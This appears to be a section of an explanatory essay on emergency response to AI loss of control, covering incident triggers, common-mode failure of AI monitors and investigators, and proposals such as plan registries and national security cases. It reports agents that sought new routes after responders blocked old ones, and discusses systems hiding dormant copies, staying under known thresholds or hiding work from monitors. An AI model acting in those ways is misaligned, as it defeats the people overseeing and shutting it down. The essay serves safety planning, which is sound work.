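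A halted system can still be dangerous when it returns. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before removing the threat brings back the original danger, much as OpenAI found when it resumed its hacking tests in July. In Gruetzemacher's worst case, which is speculative, a hostile system leaves dormant copies on people's devices and a program that revives them when there is news that restrictions may be easing. The more ordinary advice is to restart systems in a "safe mode" with limited abilities until staff have checked that the threat is gone.

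### Can anyone write triggers for unfamiliar signs?

Nuclear engineers had decades to learn which readings matter, while an AI developer may be watching for behaviour that no model has shown before. The emergency itself also lacks an agreed definition. Stix and colleagues looked for a usable definition of "loss of control" in other industries and found that the term can mean a skidding car, stolen personal data or an aircraft off its intended path. They worry that without an agreed definition, people will raise false alarms over minor events and miss early signs of serious ones.

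Developers can avoid part of the problem by copying the symptom-based procedures of nuclear plants and basing triggers on which boundary an agent crosses, whatever its reason. People must still choose the right boundaries, and there is some evidence on how such choices go wrong. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, devised eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tried them on ten cases. Five qualified for escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for neither. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part, but less well for harms that build up from many small events.

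Gomez and colleagues found four weaknesses in existing rules. Some triggers require proof of harm, but the proof may come too late, or the harm may happen where the developer cannot see it. Some rules assess each incident separately. Others use legal phrases, such as "serious harm to a person's health", that nobody can test against the data a developer holds. Rules built for single events do not fit constant, low-level harms.

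Some possible remedies come from other fields. The World Health Organization requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. EU rules make financial firms add together computer failures that share a root cause. Banks expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set limit.

These remedies were meant for regulators, but they would also suit a developer's own control room. OpenAI's three early warnings all involved agents communicating through shared systems, and a rule that grouped them might have triggered a response when no single warning did. If someone had been counting probes, a limit on their rate could also have caught the behaviour that grew during one of the company's training runs.

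Dulac and colleagues give a reason to doubt that good triggers would be enough. NASA had a list of more than 4,000 critical Space Shuttle components and, at any time, more than 3,000 waivers that let the Shuttle fly with unresolved problems. Foam had been falling off the Shuttle's fuel tank for two decades, and engineers did not fully understand why. An AI developer that sees a strange warning sign every week will face the same pressure to grant exceptions.

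### Could the system read the plan?

Unlike a reactor, an AI system can learn the procedures its operators follow. A language model's training data may include its developer's published safety rules, and an agent with access to company files might find the unpublished ones. The system could then stay just below a threshold set in those rules, or hide its work from a monitor it knows about.

Gruetzemacher deals with this by separating accidental losses of control from adversarial ones. In an accidental case, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit-breakers halt everything, and staff fix the fault and reset. In an adversarial case, where a system is deliberately working against its operators, Gruetzemacher would have officials authorise increasingly severe measures one at a time, and keep each in force until they have verified that the system is no longer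 a threat. The most drastic measures, such as shutting down power grids, could endanger billions of people, so Gruetzemacher generally would not leave them to an automatic trigger that might be wrong.

The distinction is useful for deciding how to restart, but less so in the first hour. The agents that entered Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test, yet they also searched for a new route after responders closed the old ones, so they are hard to classify. A developer could use the quick automatic stop in every case, then treat the system as adversarial during restoration until the evidence shows otherwise. Recovery from harmless faults would take longer, but responders would not have to guess a model's motives.

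Secrecy offers some protection. A developer can disclose that it uses decoys without revealing where they are, and can change its monitoring thresholds without notice. Security engineers prefer not to rely on secrets alone, because secrets leak. A stop that cuts an agent's power or network connection from outside works even if the agent knows about it, as long as the agent cannot reach the switch. AI developers can learn a good deal about this kind of stop from reactors, where the control rods fall by gravity regardless of what the reactor is doing.

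### Can responders trust their AI tools?

A night shift cannot read everything that hundreds of agents write to one another, so responders will need automated investigators like OpenAI's to sort through it. An investigator from the same model family as the agents may share their blind spots or faulty training.

Engineers call this common-mode failure. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. Having three engines protects well against one failing at random, but offers almost no protection against a mistake repeated on all three.

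Suppose a monitor and an investigator each miss 10 percent of dangerous behaviour. If their mistakes are independent, both miss

0.10 × 0.10 = 1 percent.

But if half of each one's misses come from a shared blind spot, both miss about 5.3 percent, more than five times as much. The company would think it was far better protected than it was. Perrow says backups can encourage people to take risks. Dulac and colleagues agree, and cite the *Challenger* launch, where managers relied on a second seal that failed along with the first.

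Using a model from another developer, or an older and weaker one, would reduce the risk of shared mistakes, though models trained on similar data may still make them. Simple tools, such as a firewall log that shows a connection to the internet, are safer for the most important triggers because they do not depend on any model's judgement. Staff could also hold some drills without AI assistance to find out whether they can still stop the agents.

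Gruetzemacher discusses a bolder proposal, an AI built to hunt down and destroy a rogue one. It would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, so a developer that released it would risk losing control of a second system.

### Who inspects, when rivals gain from a pause?

A reactor owner loses revenue during a shutdown but does not fall behind in a race to build the next reactor, whereas an AI developer might fall behind its competitors. Dulac and colleagues note that safety was easy to put first on a peacetime aircraft carrier because little else was at stake, but that before the *Columbia* accident NASA gave Shuttle staff screensavers counting down to a construction deadline.

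Mengesha argues that companies will tend to prepare too little for emergencies, because the company that slows down to prepare bears the cost while everyone shares the benefits. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments modelled on climate change, players who did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay stopped contributing enough to avoid it, even though they preferred to cooperate and understood the stakes.

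As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a registry of plans. A public authority would write scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, at what threshold and with what resources. A company might have to post a bond, which it would lose if its own threshold was met and it failed to act. Some filings could stay confidential, which would also keep AI models from accessing them. The registry would let a developer see in advance whether its rivals had promised to stop too, but a company could still file a threshold it never expected to reach.

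*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes giving a government agency more power. The proposal borrows from US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to write a "national security case" explaining why it was safe. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate with extensive access to the model, and require every relevant developer to fix the weakness.

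This definition solves part of the trigger problem, because an unfamiliar event counts as an incident as soon as it contradicts one of the developer's claims. But Ortega limits the proposal to models released to the public, so it would not have covered OpenAI's tests in July. Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for models they use internally.

Another proposal borrows from general disaster management. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) fit developers' safety policies into the four phases of China's emergency system: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. They find that the policies belong mainly in the first two phases, and compare their own focus to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Chinese developers would still need separate rules for when prevention fails.

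Competition probably threatens restoration, when the alarm is over and executives want to resume, more than it threatens the initial halt. Halting one agent for half an hour gives a rival almost no advantage, so a developer has little commercial reason to refuse its engineers that authority. But a developer could lose its lead if it keeps a major training run paused for weeks while investigators look for the cause. An outside inspector would therefore be most useful during restoration, and a power like the one Ortega proposes, to impose the same repair on every developer, would reduce the advantage a rival gains from the delay.
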